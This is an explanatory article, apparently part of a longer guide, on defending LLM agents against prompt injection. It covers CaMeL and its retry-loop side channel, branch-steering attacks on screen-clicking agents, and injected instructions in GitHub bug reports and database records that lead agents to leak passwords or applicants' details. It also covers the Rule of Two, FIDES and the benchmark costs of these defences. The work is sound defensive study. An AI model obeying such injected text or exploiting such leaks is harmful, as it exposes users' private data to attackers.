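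**Side channels** leak information without sending it openly. If a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition also reveals information about that secret, as does the time a step takes.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak of this type in CaMeL's own code. When a plan fails, CaMeL tries again, but the retry loop runs outside the part of the software that tracks labels. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it.

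Garby and colleagues also found errors in the labels. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into fixed text could cause the value to be labeled as trusted. In another case, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so the interpreter never labels the mark as secret and a later step can email it out. An attacker can't make the planning model write such a program, since the model doesn't read the attacker's text, but the model could still write one by chance. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers have called work on such a proof a "crucial direction".

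**Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted text** are the hardest to protect. If a user says "read this file and do what it says", the file has to control the agent. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the planning model responded to this request by writing a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. With the rules switched off, an attack got through. In a milder case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file directs, and the attacker replaces the bill. CaMeL's designers put that attack outside the scope of their defence, which is fair because no label shows which of two bills is genuine.

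### Agents that click

Agents that operate a screen have a similar difficulty, because the planning model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write long plans with a branch for each likely situation, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. An attacker can then make an advertisement look like a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's website while still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering".

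*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 74 such attacks, which succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL version. Separating the plan from the screen therefore gave little protection against these attacks, which don't need to change the plan.

The tested version had no rules about data, partly because a click alone doesn't show whether it will open a preview or confirm a payment. Zingrillo and colleagues' remedy, COBRA, instead checks the web request that follows the click. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA sets which sites, operations and values each branch may use. In its designers' own tests, it showed promise, stopping every attack in their benchmark and keeping 97% of the agent's success on clean tasks. However, COBRA needs an approved description of the website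 to check individual operations. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

### Lost tasks and extra cost

Tallam and Miller reported in mid-2025 that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used. Other teams found lower completion rates in 2026, although they used different models and set-ups. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

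Garby and colleagues measured what the rules add by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with two models.

| CaMeL version | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Without rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| With rules | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| With rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

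The rules roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of attacks that would otherwise have worked. But the benchmark understates how useful the rules are. In about two-thirds of its banking cases, the attack needs an action that a correct plan would never contain, so the planning stage stops it without the rules. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would target the values instead, as in Bob's case, where the plan was correct and only the rule helped. The completion rates are also rough estimates, since they come from only 16 different tasks.

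Even without rules, CaMeL makes tasks harder to complete because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of what each tool returns. In their tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The model's developer thus affects how much task completion falls, even though the application builder installs the defence.

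CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. A builder can offset part of this increase by using a small model for the quarantined role. If that model runs on the user's own machine, the company that hosts the planning model never receives the user's private documents.

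Attack counts are weak evidence for CaMeL, because in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, none of 949 static attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The argument from CaMeL's design and the search for flaws in it are better evidence.

### Six simpler patterns

Many products don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

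| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through retrieved data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about his own document |
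| Dual model | Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless rules catch them |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model words its answer | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the answer |

Map-reduce suits the hiring tool well. A model reads each CV separately and returns only a score from 1 to 10, and ordinary software sorts the scores. A dishonest applicant can still raise his own score, but he can't lower anyone else's or make the tool send an email. The tool can't compare two CVs directly, because no model reads both. CaMeL would protect this tool only slightly better and would be much more work to build.

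Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness by planning first, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions it takes. But the attacker can still influence who receives messages and what the messages say, so they recommend combining patterns and adding general precautions such as confirmations.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives builders a test they can apply without labels or a special interpreter. It adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta" by broadening the third property from sending data out to changing anything, so it also covers an agent that could delete files. Under the rule, a person or another reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three properties in one session.

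Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. To limit the third property, the assistant asks the user before it books or pays for anything, and it opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned. A research assistant may browse and fill in forms freely, but only in a browser without access to the user's accounts. An agent can also change its properties partway through a task, for example by browsing first and then permanently disconnecting from the outside before it opens internal files.

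Sending Bob's document needs all three properties, so under the Rule of Two a person would have to approve it every time. CaMeL can allow the legitimate request automatically because it checks the individual values as well as what the agent is able to do. The Rule of Two is still a good first check on a design, and a small firm can complete it in an afternoon. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

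### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's software kit for building agents. FIDES gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. The feature comes from a 2025 research paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

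With FIDES, the agent can choose its steps as it goes, without a complete plan in advance, and the labels of everything it has read so far limit its next action. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one report, a stranger tells the agent to read a file of passwords and publish the contents as a comment. If the agent obeys and opens the file, the software marks the whole session as private and blocks the tool for posting public comments unless a person approves.

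By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model, much as CaMeL does. But if a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public. This is convenient but bad for security, since an oversight removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether this default should be stricter. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the company has also added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant, but only for selected tools.

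### Checking plans and connecting agents

CaMeL checks its rules one call at a time, so it may detect a forbidden action only at the end of a long job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts. It maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. In Bob's case, it could detect that the recipient's address would come from the notes before the notes were opened. It then describes the problem to the planning model, which can write a better plan. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

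Several CaMeL agents working together can lose the guarantee that each has alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so an instruction hidden in the database reached its planning model as trusted text. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

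### Do these designs make agents less useful?

The loss of capability in the 2026 tests was well above what most customers would accept. Given five attempts at each computer task, Foerster and colleagues' agent solved up to 57% of what the unprotected agent could. On the first attempt, it solved 28%. Users can't let an agent try a task five times if each attempt might send an email.

Some of the loss arises because benchmark runs have no user to review and approve a payment that a rule has stopped. Garby and colleagues recovered much of the loss with an agent whose plan can state in advance that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular step. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times by replacing a payment request in a file. The agent's guarantee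 is weaker than CaMeL's, because the planning model could accept untrusted values that it should not.

Labels can also let an agent do more without supervision. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have them yet, has asked about them. The assistant may send an answer based on both emails only to people who could read both. Only Alex could, so the assistant has to ask him before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in, the assistant could have replied without asking. Without labels, a careful firm would make Alex approve the reply in either case.

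The loss in completed tasks also looks smaller when compared with the agents that firms would realistically allow. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in a benchmark, but a bank shouldn't let it read strangers' messages and make payments in the same session. If the alternative is a person approving every payment, a system that safely handles a third of them without approval saves work.

This argument doesn't hold for requests such as "deal with my inbox", where the user wants the assistant to choose its next actions based on strangers' emails. A builder can offer a narrower version that sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts meeting invitations from known colleagues. The user would still have to decide on any other action requested in an email.
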